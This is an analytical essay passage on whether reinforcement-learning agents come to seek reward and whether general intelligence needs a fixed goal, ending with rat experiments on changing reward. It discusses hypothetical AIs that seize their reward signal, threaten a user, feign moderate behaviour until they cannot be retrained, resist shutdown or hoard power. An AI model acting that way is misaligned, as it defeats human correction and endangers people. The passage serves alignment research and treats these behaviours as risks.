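Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms converge on an optimal policy, one that earns the highest possible return. These theorems do not necessarily guarantee that the robot will open the lid, even after long training.

One algorithm of this kind, value iteration, repeatedly updates a table that holds a value for every situation. High values spread backwards through the table, as they did from the bin, so a very large reward anywhere eventually raises the values of all situations that lead to it. Turner imagines an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. After enough updates, the policy is to travel there and take the drug.

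Value iteration can do this because it starts with a complete description of the environment. An agent that learns by trial and error has to come across the drug first, just as people don't become addicted to a drug merely because it exists. The theorems for such agents therefore typically assume that they try every action in every situation infinitely many times. No real agent could do this. A household robot would have to drive itself down the stairs many times, and Turner remarks that an AI that tried everything even once would soon kill itself.

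The theorems therefore don't show that a real training run will end in reward-seeking. But reward-seeking could still arise where they don't apply, because a planner can discover the lid by thinking. Even where their assumptions hold, the theorems describe only the agent's behaviour, not what it wants.

### Gwern's objection

In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, objects that the claim fails even for those methods, because a model-free method can produce a network that plans. Gwern's example is the pair of networks described earlier, one of which learned to follow the reward from one lever to the other, although the algorithm that trained it contains no model of the levers.

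This is a strong objection to any argument that moves from how the algorithm works to what the trained network aims at. Turner's argument also depends on networks being able to plan, since a robot can refuse to press the button only if it foresees what pressing would do to it. But the lever game shows less about reward optimisers, because getting the reward is the whole task and the network never has to choose between the reward and the task.

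Gwern and Turner also disagree about AlphaZero, which combines a search with a network that evaluates positions. Turner says the whole system may pursue whatever the network learned to value, which could be something that once correlated with winning, such as capturing pieces. Gwern replies that a deeper search corrects such mistakes, because it reaches finished games and scores them by the actual result. Go programs of this type, which are rewarded for winning regardless of the margin, are known for giving up territory when they are ahead if that makes victory more certain.

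Gwern is right about systems that search deeply. With a shallow search, the choice of move depends mainly on the network's estimates, and Turner's description may fit better. Turner accepts that a system would be optimising reward if most of its strength came from searching over the reward directly, so the dispute is partly about how much of a system's strength comes from search. Even with a very deep search, AlphaZero would never tamper with its reward signal, because its model of the world contains only board positions.

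Systems like these help explain why so many researchers expected trained agents to maximise reward. In the mid-2010s, the field's most admired results came from programs that chose the action with the highest estimated value. Developers of language models now rely mainly on policy-gradient methods, the methods Turner's essay covers.

### Will more capable agents plan for reward?

Some of Turner's critics reply that policy gradients are irrelevant because the most capable agents will be planners, whatever method produces them. An agent running a company or a research programme has to compare plans that nobody has tried, so it needs some way to rank their outcomes. If it ranks them by predicted reward, greater intelligence will make it better at getting reward.

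The first half of this argument is plausible, but an agent can rank outcomes by something other than reward. People plan their most important decisions, and some people plan to sacrifice their lives for others. Many also say they would refuse to enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give them a lifetime of perfect simulated experiences. A critic can reply that people do pursue reward but are bad at it, and that the thought of abandoning their families makes them predict a reward so negative that it outweighs a lifetime of pleasure. This could be true of some people, but a theory that explains both entering the machine and refusing it doesn't predict much.

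Turner's view of people is more mixed than his essay's title suggests. In a footnote, he guesses that most people, unless very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. This is close to the choice he uses to define a reward optimiser, although he says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signals. He expects generally intelligent agents to want reward to some extent, but less than they want other things.

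An agent can also plan for reward in two different ways. In a comment on *Physics of RL*, Steven Byrnes imagines a health app that earns reward according to its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. If the app treats the scoring process as part of the world it can change, it might take over the computer and set its own reward as high as possible. If it treats the scoring process as fixed, it might force the user to exercise by threatening to kill them. The second app has no incentive to tamper with its reward, but it still plans to maximise what the reward function measures, so an argument that agents won't seize control of their reward does not rule out this kind of agent.

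### Language models that already know about reward

Turner's essay leaves open what happens when training on reward starts from a language model. In 2022 Turner was responding to the suggestion that an agent early in training might think "if putting trash away will lead to reward, then do it". Turner replied that a robot working in a blue room could equally think "if putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue, then do it", and nobody expects training to make it obsessed with blue walls. In 2025 Turner conceded that this reply had overlooked pre-training. A language model can have thoughts about reward from the start, and training on human feedback may well strengthen them. Turner now regards this as a question for experiments.

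For language models, the concession removes one of the essay's main supports. It doesn't establish that they become reward optimisers, because training favours a thought only if it affects what the model does and brings in more reward than the alternatives. Olli Järviniemi praised the essay in a review for the forum where it appeared, then withdrew the review and later reinstated it with a clarification. Järviniemi still agrees that trained agents aren't reward-seekers by definition, but thinks that some forms of reward-seeking are very likely in practice. Experimental results so far are mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking grew over a training run of OpenAI's o3, while vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, found no such effect in the open model Olmo 3.

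### Which learners each side is right about

Turner is right about a model-free learner that starts with no concept of reward and rarely or never tries the actions that would separate reward from the task. The bin robot trained from scratch is such a learner, and it will probably develop habits or goals about rubbish.

Gwern is right about systems that choose actions by searching for the highest predicted reward. AIXI is the purest example. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but doubts that real training produces anything like it. Gwern is also right about a network that has learned to follow reward from one lever to another, at least within the range of situations it learned to handle.

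Gwern is right that a model-free algorithm can produce a planner that has learned to care about particular things, like clean floors, and Turner is right that such a planner may have no interest in its reward signal. We can't infer which outcomes an agent prefers from the fact that it plans.

Language models trained on reward may or may not come to aim at it. Reward-seeking is more likely in them than in the bin robot because they have a concept of reward, train on a wide range of tasks, and can plan. But they also begin with many other habits and motives learned from human text, and if these earn nearly as much reward as reward-seeking would, training will do little to replace them.

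## Whether general intelligence needs a fixed top-level goal

A robot that cares about clean floors, and not about its reward signal, could still have a fixed top-level goal. Everything else it pursues might be a means to clean floors, and that goal might never change, whatever the robot learned. Many writers on the dangers of AI have assumed that a very capable machine would work this way. If they are right, every general intelligence has a fixed goal, whether or not that goal is reward, and more capable minds would lose the human habit of revising goals.

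### The wrapper-mind

In June 2022 nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on AI, asked why anyone should assume that a generally intelligent AI would have a fixed goal, and identified four assumptions behind the idea. The first is that the AI has a single terminal goal, which it pursues for its own sake. The second is that nothing in the AI's own workings ever changes this goal. The third is that the goal determines when the AI uses each of its abilities and for what purpose. The fourth is that nothing the AI discovers while using those abilities can alter the goal. nostalgebraist later called an agent like this a wrapper-mind, because the goal surrounds the abilities without being one of them.

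Suppose a wrapper-mind's fixed goal is to make paperclips, and it plays chess for money to buy wire. It wins because it is good at chess, since wanting paperclips doesn't help it decide where to move a bishop. The goal determines which tasks it takes on but adds no skill at any of them. nostalgebraist sees human abilities such as planning as general tools that people can use for many different goals, and that work properly without a fixed top-level goal.

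People became far more capable than other apes, and writers on AI often cite this as a precedent for rapid progress in machines. Yet people change their goals and often welcome the change, so the only human-level intelligence we know seems to lack a fixed top-level goal. People could still have a hidden one, such as de Font-Reaulx's basic value, but anyone who relies on such a goal has to give evidence that it exists.

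Richard Loosemore criticised a related view in the mid-2010s, in *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*. He accepts that reinforcement learning works in small, local circuits, but objects to the idea that maximising one reward signal could control a whole mind. A student in a library might, for example, solve an equation with L'Hôpital's rule, a method from calculus. On the crudest account, the student once tried this at random, out of quintillions of possible actions that included singing on the table, and reward made the student more likely to do it again. Behaviourists avoided such absurdities by adding mechanisms to the theory, until the added mechanisms provided the whole explanation.

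A commenter replied that modern researchers count any method that earns reward as reinforcement learning, including methods that plan ahead. Loosemore answered that if thousands of components working together already produce sensible plans, there is no reason for the final choice to depend on a single number. His argument is close to nostalgebraist's point about the wrapper. It shows that the number might be unnecessary, but not that a mind with one would fail.

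Loosemore's forecasts have not held up well. He predicted that a reinforcement learner would need all the computing power in the local galactic cluster to learn to cook a meal. Developers now use reward to improve systems that write software and prove theorems, although Loosemore could fairly count those systems' pre-training as machinery beyond reinforcement learning.

### Values that change with understanding

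In a later essay, nostalgebraist describes a child who loves "spaceships" at eight, astronautical engineering at eighteen, and research on spin glasses, a type of disordered magnet, at thirty. The eight-year-old doesn't need to understand orbital mechanics for these later interests to develop. A wrapper-mind that began with the child's goal would acquire the adult's abilities and use them all for "spaceships", as it first understood the word. It might realise that its idea of a spaceship was confused, but it would not want to improve that idea.

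Another example is a parent who claims to love a child unconditionally. If the child died, the parent would not go on loving the body in the same way. If a machine turned the child's mind into Napoleon's, the parent might not love the resulting person. A parent who considers such a machine, perhaps for the first time, learns something about their love. In nostalgebraist's view, people value things in the world, so their values have to be open to revision as they come to understand the world better.

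One reader preferred to say that the parent's love had not changed, and that the parent had only described it more accurately, as something that affects decisions when the parent thinks of a being sufficiently like the child. This reading fits the parent better than the spaceship lover, who at thirty cares about something they could not have imagined at eight. But a sceptic could suppose that the spaceship lover had liked intricate physical puzzles all along.

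Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, points out that many theorists explain such cases by treating human values as one very complicated goal, which a person would work out fully only after long reflection. On this view, the spaceship lover is learning more about a goal they already had, and the examples show only that people don't yet know their top-level goal. But nobody has shown that reflection leads each person to a single goal. Different people might reach different conclusions, and the same person might reach different ones depending on which books they read first.

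### Goals that depend on the situation

Quintin Pope suggested an alternative to the wrapper-mind, in which the goals an agent learns form a distribution that depends on the situation and shifts with experience. For example, a person at a desk on Monday morning will probably try to finish a report, but might chat to a colleague instead. The probabilities will be different at dinner that evening, and will have changed again after a year in another job. None of these goals has to be the real one that the others serve.

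Pope and Turner's shard theory is an attempt to explain how such a distribution forms. After earning reward for binning many cans, the robot may have a shard, or learned influence, that favours plans ending with rubbish in the bin and becomes active when the robot sees or thinks about rubbish. If the robot has also lost reward for waking the dog, it may have another shard that works against plans that disturb the dog.

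Suppose the dog is asleep beside a crisp packet. Taking the packet now gets 5 points from the rubbish shard and −8 from the dog shard, for a total of −3. Ignoring the packet gets 0. Waiting until the dog has gone and then taking the packet gets 4 from the rubbish shard, because of the delay, and nothing from the dog shard, so the robot waits. If the dog is in the garden, the dog shard is inactive and the robot takes the packet at once. Shard theorists call this bidding or bargaining, although the shards are only patterns in a network.

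A mathematician could write these totals as one function of the situation, just as a single reward function can cover both hunger and fullness. The robot still wouldn't be a wrapper-mind, because it doesn't consult that function, and new experience can change either of the shards that produce it.

A shard has no effect unless something activates it. In an online debate about shard theory, one participant imagines a person who dislikes spiders accepting a bet to sleep in a haunted house. The person never pictures the night in any detail, so the dislike doesn't influence the decision. They wake up with a spider on their nose. Someone who had noticed the dislike could adopt "no spiders" as a rule and check each plan against it. The participant expects a mature agent to do this with all its shards, working out what each one favours and pursuing that directly. Eventually it would combine the results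 into a single goal and become a wrapper-mind.

A critic replied that the rule works only because the person dislikes spiders, and that without the dislike, the person would notice that the plan involved spiders and carry on planning. Explicit rules clearly extend a dislike to situations that would not otherwise have triggered it. Replacing everything else with a single goal is a much larger step, and the participant who proposed it admitted to being unsure what mechanism would cause it.

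### Would a changing mind make its goals permanent?

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligent AI, argues that changing goals eventually give way to stable ones. His example is a werewolf. The human and the wolf want different things, and each, while in control, would prefer to stay in control. If either finds a way to end the transformations, it will do so, and the werewolf's goals will stop switching.

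The argument works even if most of the agent's goals don't lead it to fix its goals permanently. Suppose its goals change once a year, and each new set has a 2 per cent chance of making it do so. Because permanently fixed goals are never replaced, the chance that the agent's goals are still changing falls each year, and after a century it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent.

The reasoning behind each self's preference is old. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a paperclip maximiser wondering whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It picks whichever choice would lead to more paperclips, which is nearly always to keep its present goal. Häggström also describes an exception, in which a more powerful AI that can read the maximiser's goal orders it to switch, and it obeys if doing so would lead to more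 paperclips. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives a gentler example, in which an agent changes its goals so that it will always honour contracts, because others will then make deals with it.

In all these cases the agent judges the change by its present goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) show in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that goal preservation depends on this assumption. It is natural to assume this of a paperclip maximiser, but people don't always judge changes this way. A student who goes to university hoping to come out with better values judges the change partly by standards they don't have yet. People also resist some changes, like becoming addicted to a drug, while welcoming others, like learning to enjoy opera. A mind like this might keep a few of its values fixed and let the rest change.

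nostalgebraist's answer to Bensinger is that unchecked optimisers do badly in practice. An agent that pushes one measure as far as it will go tends to make extreme choices, which look excellent by that measure and terrible by almost any other. If the bin robot cared only about the number of items in the bin, it would do useful work up to a point and then start tearing up newspapers to have more to throw away. Its owners would retrain it, so training should favour agents with several influences that hold each other back.

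But tearing up newspapers is a failure only by the owners' standards, and the robot is doing very well by its own. If it were clever enough to foresee retraining, it could behave moderately until nobody was able to retrain it. So nostalgebraist's answer is good for agents that people can still correct and that can't hide what they want, but it is much weaker for an agent that has escaped correction.

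Bensinger's argument is also about what happens to a mind over time, not what makes it intelligent. The werewolf is no more intelligent after the transformations stop. Even if every general intelligence eventually fixed its goals, it would have been generally intelligent beforehand.

### What coherence arguments prove

Coherence arguments are meant to show that an agent with inconsistent preferences will lose out by its own standards. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea, a trader can charge them a penny for each swap to a drink they prefer and repeat the cycle indefinitely. Some theorists conclude that capable agents will come to act as if they were maximising one consistent quantity.

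These arguments are less conclusive about preferences that change over time. Suppose a collector prefers a landscape on odd days and a portrait on even days, and pays a dealer £1 every day to swap them. If the collector cares which picture is on the wall each day, the preference is consistent because it includes the date, and the £365 spent over a year is well spent. In the same way, it can make sense to pay to heat a house every evening and let it cool overnight.

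The case is different if the collector cares only about which painting they will own at the end of the year, but changes their mind every day about which one they want. They could have ended up with the same painting for at most £1. They would have preferred that on every day of the year, whichever painting they wanted at the time, so changing their mind made them worse off by every standard they ever held.

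The collector could remedy this by fixing the preference permanently, but could also foresee the changes and refuse to trade, or the odd-day and even-day selves could agree to toss a coin and abide by the result. A lasting agreement between the selves would look much like a fixed goal from outside. This gives Bensinger some support, but only for changes that the agent can foresee and that put its present and future selves in conflict over the same outcome. If the collector learned that the landscape was a forgery, refusing to switch to the portrait would be a mistake.

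The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions apply to an agent's preferences at one time, so the agent can later replace one coherent set of preferences with another without violating them. The conditions also constrain only the agent's choices, not how the agent produces them. An agent made up of shards that had resolved their conflicts could therefore meet every condition without having a top-level goal.

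### Does varied training produce a fixed goal?

Thane Ruthenis's *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* gives a different reason to expect wrapper-minds, based on training rather than on the nature of intelligence. Suppose training rewards an agent according to some function R. In a simple environment, quick habits can score as well as explicit planning for R and take much less computation. For example, a robot trained to collect rubbish in one kitchen could do well by picking up crinkly things.

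But if the robot trains in a thousand different places, some of them will contain crinkly bags of shopping. Ruthenis argues that pursuing any substitute for R will fail to achieve R in some environment, so if the environments are varied enough, only an agent that explicitly pursues R will keep scoring well. Some of these environments will also have very few resources. An agent that used any of those resources for other goals would fail there, and training would gradually remove those goals until the agent pursued R at the expense of everything else.

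The example in the discussion is a program that learns to find cheese in mazes. With varied enough training, it should go for the cheese itself rather than the place where cheese usually is, ideally even in a maze with strange geometry and unfamiliar cheese. Ruthenis doesn't mean that the agent would seize its reward signal.

A critic objects that the argument confuses how an agent makes decisions with what it pursues. A wrapper-mind with some other goal, X, could score just as well in order to survive training. Ruthenis replies that such an agent would behave as an R-pursuer in more and more situations as training became more varied. The critic answers that it would still pursue X as soon as it could get away with it.

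The critic also finds the argument close to circular. If a trained agent turned out not to pursue R, Ruthenis could always say that the training had not been varied enough. An agent can also avoid further changes to its network in other ways, such as ceasing to explore or breaking out of the training process.

Ruthenis then restated the argument for an environment so varied that the agent can't store all the habits it would need. The agent has to invent new strategies as it goes, so training must build something that generates them. Ruthenis more or less equates this generator with general intelligence. Since training builds only what helps to earn reward, the generator should produce strategies for achieving R and be able to overrule older habits that no longer achieve it.

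The critics agree that a general agent needs a way to generate strategies, but deny that it has to aim at R. The agent's ordinary influences could activate this ability when it is useful. A habit such as "in a strange place, think about how to get back to a familiar one" would be enough to trigger it. People evolved a general ability to plan, and they use it to design cathedrals and to avoid having children. A mutation that made all human plans serve reproduction might have spread, but apparently none did. One critic adds that a network could generate a goal like "win this game of Go" directly from the situation, without first representing R and deriving the goal from it.

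Ruthenis asked what would supply an agent's goals in an environment unlike any it had met. "The situation" is not much of an answer when the situation is entirely new, but the goals could come from a mixture of old influences, as they seem to when a person moves to a foreign country. By the end of the exchange, Ruthenis thought that whatever generates the goals might be a fixed wrapper, emerge from the shards, or be something more complicated than either. Ruthenis also agreed that varied training pushes towards wrapper-minds but is not the only influence on the outcome, and that people are not wrapper-minds but can sometimes act like them.

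In this modest form the argument is reasonable, and it fits the simulations in *Physics of RL*, in which varied training favoured strategies that carry over between environments. But it gives no reason to think that an agent becomes generally intelligent only after the pressure has taken full effect. Human ancestors lived in varied surroundings for a very long time and became generally intelligent without coming to pursue genetic fitness.

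### Builders and hoarders

Nesov grants that people are not wrapper-minds, and expects that sufficiently human-like AIs would not be either. But such minds may build others with fixed goals. An agent that wants a forest preserved for a million years may not trust its own interests to stay the same, so it may build a machine whose goal of protecting the forest never changes. Nesov adds that a wrapper-mind would be an exceptionally efficient way to achieve large goals, so never building one would waste much of what the universe could offer.

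The builder would have to write down permanently what it wanted, and an agent that has often changed its mind has good reason to be cautious about that. Someone who at eight had built a machine to fill the world with spaceships would probably regret it at thirty. nostalgebraist thinks that anyone whose values differed even slightly from the machine's goal would find the result alien. However, one impatient builder might be enough to create such a machine, and that builder could go ahead even if it was wrong about its values. Nesov's argument therefore bears more on AI safety, where it is worrying, than on what intelligence requires.

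Another commenter, TekhneMakre, argues that a mind with shifting goals still seeks resources. The argument builds on instrumental convergence, the idea that things such as money, power and survival are useful for almost any final goal. A person who doesn't know whether they will want to sail or paint next year has a reason to save money now. In the 2026 essay *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz similarly writes that power is especially useful to an agent that is uncertain what its ultimate goal will be.

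This reasoning assumes that the agent wants its future goals to succeed, but the werewolf's human self doesn't want that. Money in the bank would only help the wolf, so the human should spend it now or use it to prevent the next transformation. Bensinger and TekhneMakre therefore describe agents with opposite attitudes to their later selves, although either kind might be dangerous to the people around it.

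Having many goals at once also complicates the argument. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that an action that helps an agent achieve one final goal need not help it achieve its goals as a whole. If an agent wanted paperclips but also wanted people to be free to switch it off, resisting shutdown to get more paperclips would work against the second goal. A mind whose goals shift could have reasons not to hoard resources, depending on what those goals included.

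### Amodei's objection and his critics

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects the idea that an AI pursues a single goal, citing evidence from his company's models. He opposes the argument that an AI trained on many tasks in many environments will learn to seek power in general, because power helps with most of those tasks, and will eventually seek it at humanity's expense. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he says this argument depends on an unstated assumption that the AI is "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", which it pursues by whatever means work best.

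According to Amodei, real models are much more complicated psychologically than a system with one fixed top-level goal. In pre-training they acquire a wide range of human-like motives, or personas, from human writing. Anthropic compares a network at this stage to an author, who has to understand the beliefs and desires of the characters in a story. Amodei believes that post-training mostly selects among these personas and gives the model few new goals. Post-training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so the model doesn't have to work out every method from the desired result.

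*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a similar objection to treating an intelligent agent as a "unitary optimizer". It attributes the success of language models to how readily they adapt to context. A model's answers to different prompts may seem to express inconsistent values. This apparent inconsistency is better evidence against a simple goal than against a fixed one. A model whose only goal was to please whoever was asking would also give inconsistent answers, much as the freelancer who cared only about money moved from websites to cookbooks.

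Amodei thinks a mind without a top-level goal could still be dangerous. He argues that models develop many strange behaviours, and that some will probably be focused and persistent, especially as developers train models to work coherently on longer tasks. Some may also be destructive. A model might have a power-hungry personality, perhaps picked up from fiction, without having reasoned its way to seeking power.

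Mowshowitz calls Amodei's description of the opposing argument a straw man, and quotes a reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Bensinger works. Yudkowsky says the number of things a superintelligence wants makes no difference to how dangerous it is. Writers describe a machine that wants only paperclips because the example is easy to follow, but one that wanted paperclips and staples would be just as dangerous. If it gave each paperclip 2 points and each staple 3, and both took a gram of steel, it would turn all the steel into staples. Adding a hundred other products to its list would change what it made, but would not protect anything left off.

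Yudkowsky is right about the number of goals, but his machine still has a fixed list of them with fixed weights, and it maximises the total. Amodei doubts this picture too, since he also denies that models pursue their goals in a clean, calculating way. nostalgebraist's objection to wrapper-minds likewise concerns goals that thought can't alter, however many there are.

Mowshowitz replies that psychological complexity is a way of coping with limitations, so he expects it to fall away as an AI becomes more capable and starts to act optimally. He thinks the same thing happens when people become very advanced in a field.

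A commenter who defended a position like Amodei's argued that research on human expertise fits poorly with the idea that general intelligence needs a fixed top-level goal, because novices tend to reason from consequences, while experts have trained themselves to see the right move and make it. The commenter imagined an AI programmer that understands the argument that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing the software, finds no flaw in it, and keeps writing code, because it has learned to write code rather than to maximise the probability that the code exists. An opponent replied that the most instructive cases are highly competitive ones, where agents who do reason from consequences can win by a wide margin. Human history has examples that support both views.

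Steven Byrnes accepts most of what Amodei says about current models but expects the next stage of AI to be ruthless. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), he argues that an AI can achieve impressive things in only two practical ways, by imitating people or by searching for actions that bring about the future it wants. He thinks that language models get nearly all their ability from imitation, and that they are not ruthless because the people they imitate mostly aren't. A superintelligence would have to go far beyond anything people have written, so it would need to search for actions instead.

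Byrnes proposes a test in which millions of language models are sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, to see whether they invent new sciences and industries, as people did after the Stone Age. Byrnes thinks today's models would fail. To succeed, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep based on what those ideas achieved. Over the centuries, the influence of the human text they were trained on would fade.

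One reader asked whether a model could learn from people how to invent things and also learn their restraint. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying mathematics, but not the learning that changed the person. The proofs that AI systems produced later in 2026 show that models can already go some way beyond what people have written. But a new proof in an existing field is a much smaller achievement than a thousand years of unaided science, so the proofs don't settle the disagreement.

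Humans would pass the sealed-world test, and most are not ruthless. Byrnes treats this as an exception that needs explaining, because in Byrnes's account human brains also learn from reward and plan for what they want. Byrnes's explanation is that evolution gave people social instincts. If that is correct, people's restraint comes from what their brains find rewarding, and general intelligence would not provide it by itself.

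## How human and animal goals depend on a changing reward

If people's restraint comes from what their brains find rewarding, human goals depend on rewards that can change within hours. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* gives examples besides the familiar one of food and hunger. Warmth is more pleasant to someone cold and coolness to someone hot, and even seawater tastes good to an animal that is short of salt. An animal might have to experience the changed reward before it wanted anything different, or its wants might change at once. Researchers can test which happens in rats by changing a rat's needs overnight and then watching what it does before it has learned anything new.

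### Spoiling a reward

In a devaluation experiment, researchers teach an animal to work for a food, make the food unattractive, and see whether the animal still works for it. Adams and Dickinson reported an early example in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). They taught hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. Some rats then ate pellets shortly before an injection of lithium chloride made them ill, and after several rounds of this they ate fewer pellets. Other rats ate pellets and were made ill at separate times. In the final test the lever produced no pellets, so pressing it could not teach the rats that pellets had become worse. The rats that had been made ill soon after eating pellets pressed less than the others.

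A purely model-free learner would have kept pressing, because its stored value for the lever came from pellets it had enjoyed and no press had ever had a bad result. The rats apparently combined their knowledge that the lever led to pellets with their new dislike of the pellets.

Later experiments complicated this. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), 16 thirsty rats had to perform two actions in sequence to get a sip of sugar water, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Eight rats received lithium chloride straight after their only session with sugar. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. During that session, both groups had performed the first action about six times a minute and the second about seven times.

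The next day, with no sugar on offer, the rats that had been ill immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often. In a further experiment, rats that tasted the spoiled sugar before the test performed the first action less often too. So the rats went on starting the sequence until they had found out by tasting the sugar that they no longer liked it.

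Some habits continue unchanged for a while after a reward loses its value. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had learned to dislike sugar pellets pressed their levers as much as rats that still liked them, and pressed less only when the pellets returned.

### Wanting something that was always disgusting

It is harder to make an animal want something it has only ever disliked. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tried this with 12 rats and a solution three times as salty as seawater. A metal lever slid out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and then a tube delivered the salt solution into the rat's mouth. A different lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. The rats didn't have to press anything. After at least 50 pairings, they turned away when the salt lever appeared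 and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

One night the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe shortage of salt. None of the rats had ever experienced such a shortage. The next day the levers came out with no salt or sugar, and the rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared. They sniffed, grasped and gnawed it, and pushed it down over ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the other two levers did not increase.

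The rats did not taste the salt again until later that day. When they did, they made 40 times as many of the mouth movements that rats make in response to pleasant tastes as they had before. Overnight they drank 20.67 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with 2.67 ml when their salt levels were normal. Several days later, with their salt levels restored, the lever had lost most of its attraction.

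This is strong evidence that a want can reverse without new experience of the reward, but Robinson and Berridge point out that learning to approach the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to see another lever as attractive. They also cite earlier studies in which rats short of salt did not work for it until they had tasted it in that state. This experiment showed an immediate change in how attractive the rats found a cue, and that may be easier to change than a plan.

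Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, seems to behave in a similar way. Many neuroscientists think that dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it predicted, the quantity that temporal-difference learning uses. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, fed rats until they were full and found that a cue for food then triggered less dopamine release, even though the rats had not experienced the cue and the food together since becoming full.

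### One value for each kind of reward

A learner that stores one value per cue can't do what the salt-deprived rats did. Suppose each dose of salt has given it a reward of −1, so the salt lever's value has settled at −1. An injection changes the learner's body but not this value. If salt now gives a reward of +1, and each taste moves the stored value a tenth of the way towards the latest reward, the value is −0.8 after one taste and doesn't rise above zero until the seventh. The rats changed their behaviour before tasting the salt again. Including the body's need for salt in the state doesn't solve this by itself, because the learner has no experience of the new state.

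Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose a simple remedy. The animal learns a separate value for each kind of reward, such as salt, sugar and water, and adds them up according to what it needs now. They write the total reward in a situation x as

r(x) = Σ mᵢ rᵢ(x)

Here rᵢ is the amount of reward of kind i, and mᵢ is a weight that reflects the present need for it. The animal learns each value Vᵢ by the temporal-difference method, using only that kind of reward. If the weights stay the same, the total value is

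V(x) = E[Σ mᵢrᵢ(x) + γ Σ mᵢrᵢ(x′) + …]
= Σ mᵢ E[rᵢ(x) + γrᵢ(x′) + …]
= Σ mᵢVᵢ(x)

E means the expected amount, and x′ is the next situation. The second line moves the weights outside the expectation, leaving the separate value for each kind of reward inside. The animal can therefore store the separate values and calculate the total when needed.

In the salt experiment, the animal learns that the salt lever predicts 1 unit of salt and no sugar. While its body has plenty of salt, the weight for salt is −1 and the weight for sugar is +1:

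V(salt lever) = (−1 × 1) + (1 × 0) = −1

If the injections raise the weight for salt to +1, the same stored values give

V(salt lever) = (1 × 1) + (1 × 0) = +1

The sugar lever is worth +1 both before and after the rats are deprived of salt. The rats have learned nothing new about the salt lever, but they now approach it. In the simulation by Millidge and colleagues, a weight of 0.5 for salt matched the rats' behaviour.

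This doesn't prove that rats work this way. A rat could instead plan, by remembering that the lever leads to a salty taste and working out that its body needs salt. Millidge and colleagues accept that mammals may also do this, but they note that fruit flies, which have no cortex, adjust their behaviour to their bodily needs too, which makes a mechanism that doesn't require planning attractive.

Recordings from dopamine neurons provide some direct evidence for this. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings from a monkey that saw pictures predicting juice or banana. Seven of the 19 neurons responded to value differently depending on which food was coming. One fired less than usual when the picture predicted a large piece of banana, even though this was the monkey's second-favourite reward. But these are very few neurons, all from one animal, and most of them responded to a mixture of the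 two rewards.

The derivation also assumes that needs stay constant until the rewards arrive. A hungry animal expecting ten meals in a row would value the tenth as if it would still be hungry, although it would be full long before then. To avoid this mistake, it would have to account for how each meal changes its needs.

### Keeping the body near a set point

Homeostatic reinforcement learning does account for this, because Keramati and Gutkin define reward as movement towards the body's ideal state, or set point. The earlier meal example involved only one need, but the distance from the set point can combine several.

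Suppose an animal is 1 unit short of food and 3 units short of water, and we measure its distance from its set point with Pythagoras's theorem. It starts √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16, units away. A unit of water would reduce the distance to 2.24, for a reward of 0.93. A unit of food would reduce it only to 3, for a reward of 0.16, so the animal drinks. After three drinks, it is 1 unit away and needs only food. The reward for a unit of food is now 1, and the reward for another drink would be −0.41.

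Like the freelancer who cared only about money, this animal changes its goals while its target stays fixed. But homeostatic learning doesn't explain the salt-deprived rats by itself. Millidge and colleagues point out that existing versions store one overall value for each situation, so they too need new experience after a change. They suggest combining the two ideas by making each weight proportional to the body's ideal level minus its present level. The weight for salt would then be negative after too much salt and positive after too little.

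Bodily needs don't account for everything animals seek. *Where does value come from?* (Juechems and Summerfield, 2019) cites experiments in which animals kept eating after researchers had put food directly into their stomachs, and drank sweetened water with no nutritional value. Evolution may have made sweetness rewarding because sweet foods usually provided energy, but the animals were responding to the sweetness itself.

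*A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (Schultz, 2024) argues that survival and evolution require organisms to maximise reward, which is nearly the opposite of the homeostatic view. If dopamine neurons respond to rewards that are better than predicted, a reward that was at first surprisingly good soon produces no response. Someone who expects £5 and gets £10 has a prediction error of +5. Once they have learned to expect £10, they need £15 to get the same response. Schultz argues that this drives animals towards better and better rewards, with no natural stopping point.

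This seems true of money and status more often than of water. Even with money, people sometimes behave as though they had a set point. Juechems and Summerfield mention taxi drivers who tend to go home once they have earned a certain amount, even on busy days when another hour would pay unusually well. A driver maximising income would work longer on busy days and stop early on slow ones.

### A brain with an innate source of reward

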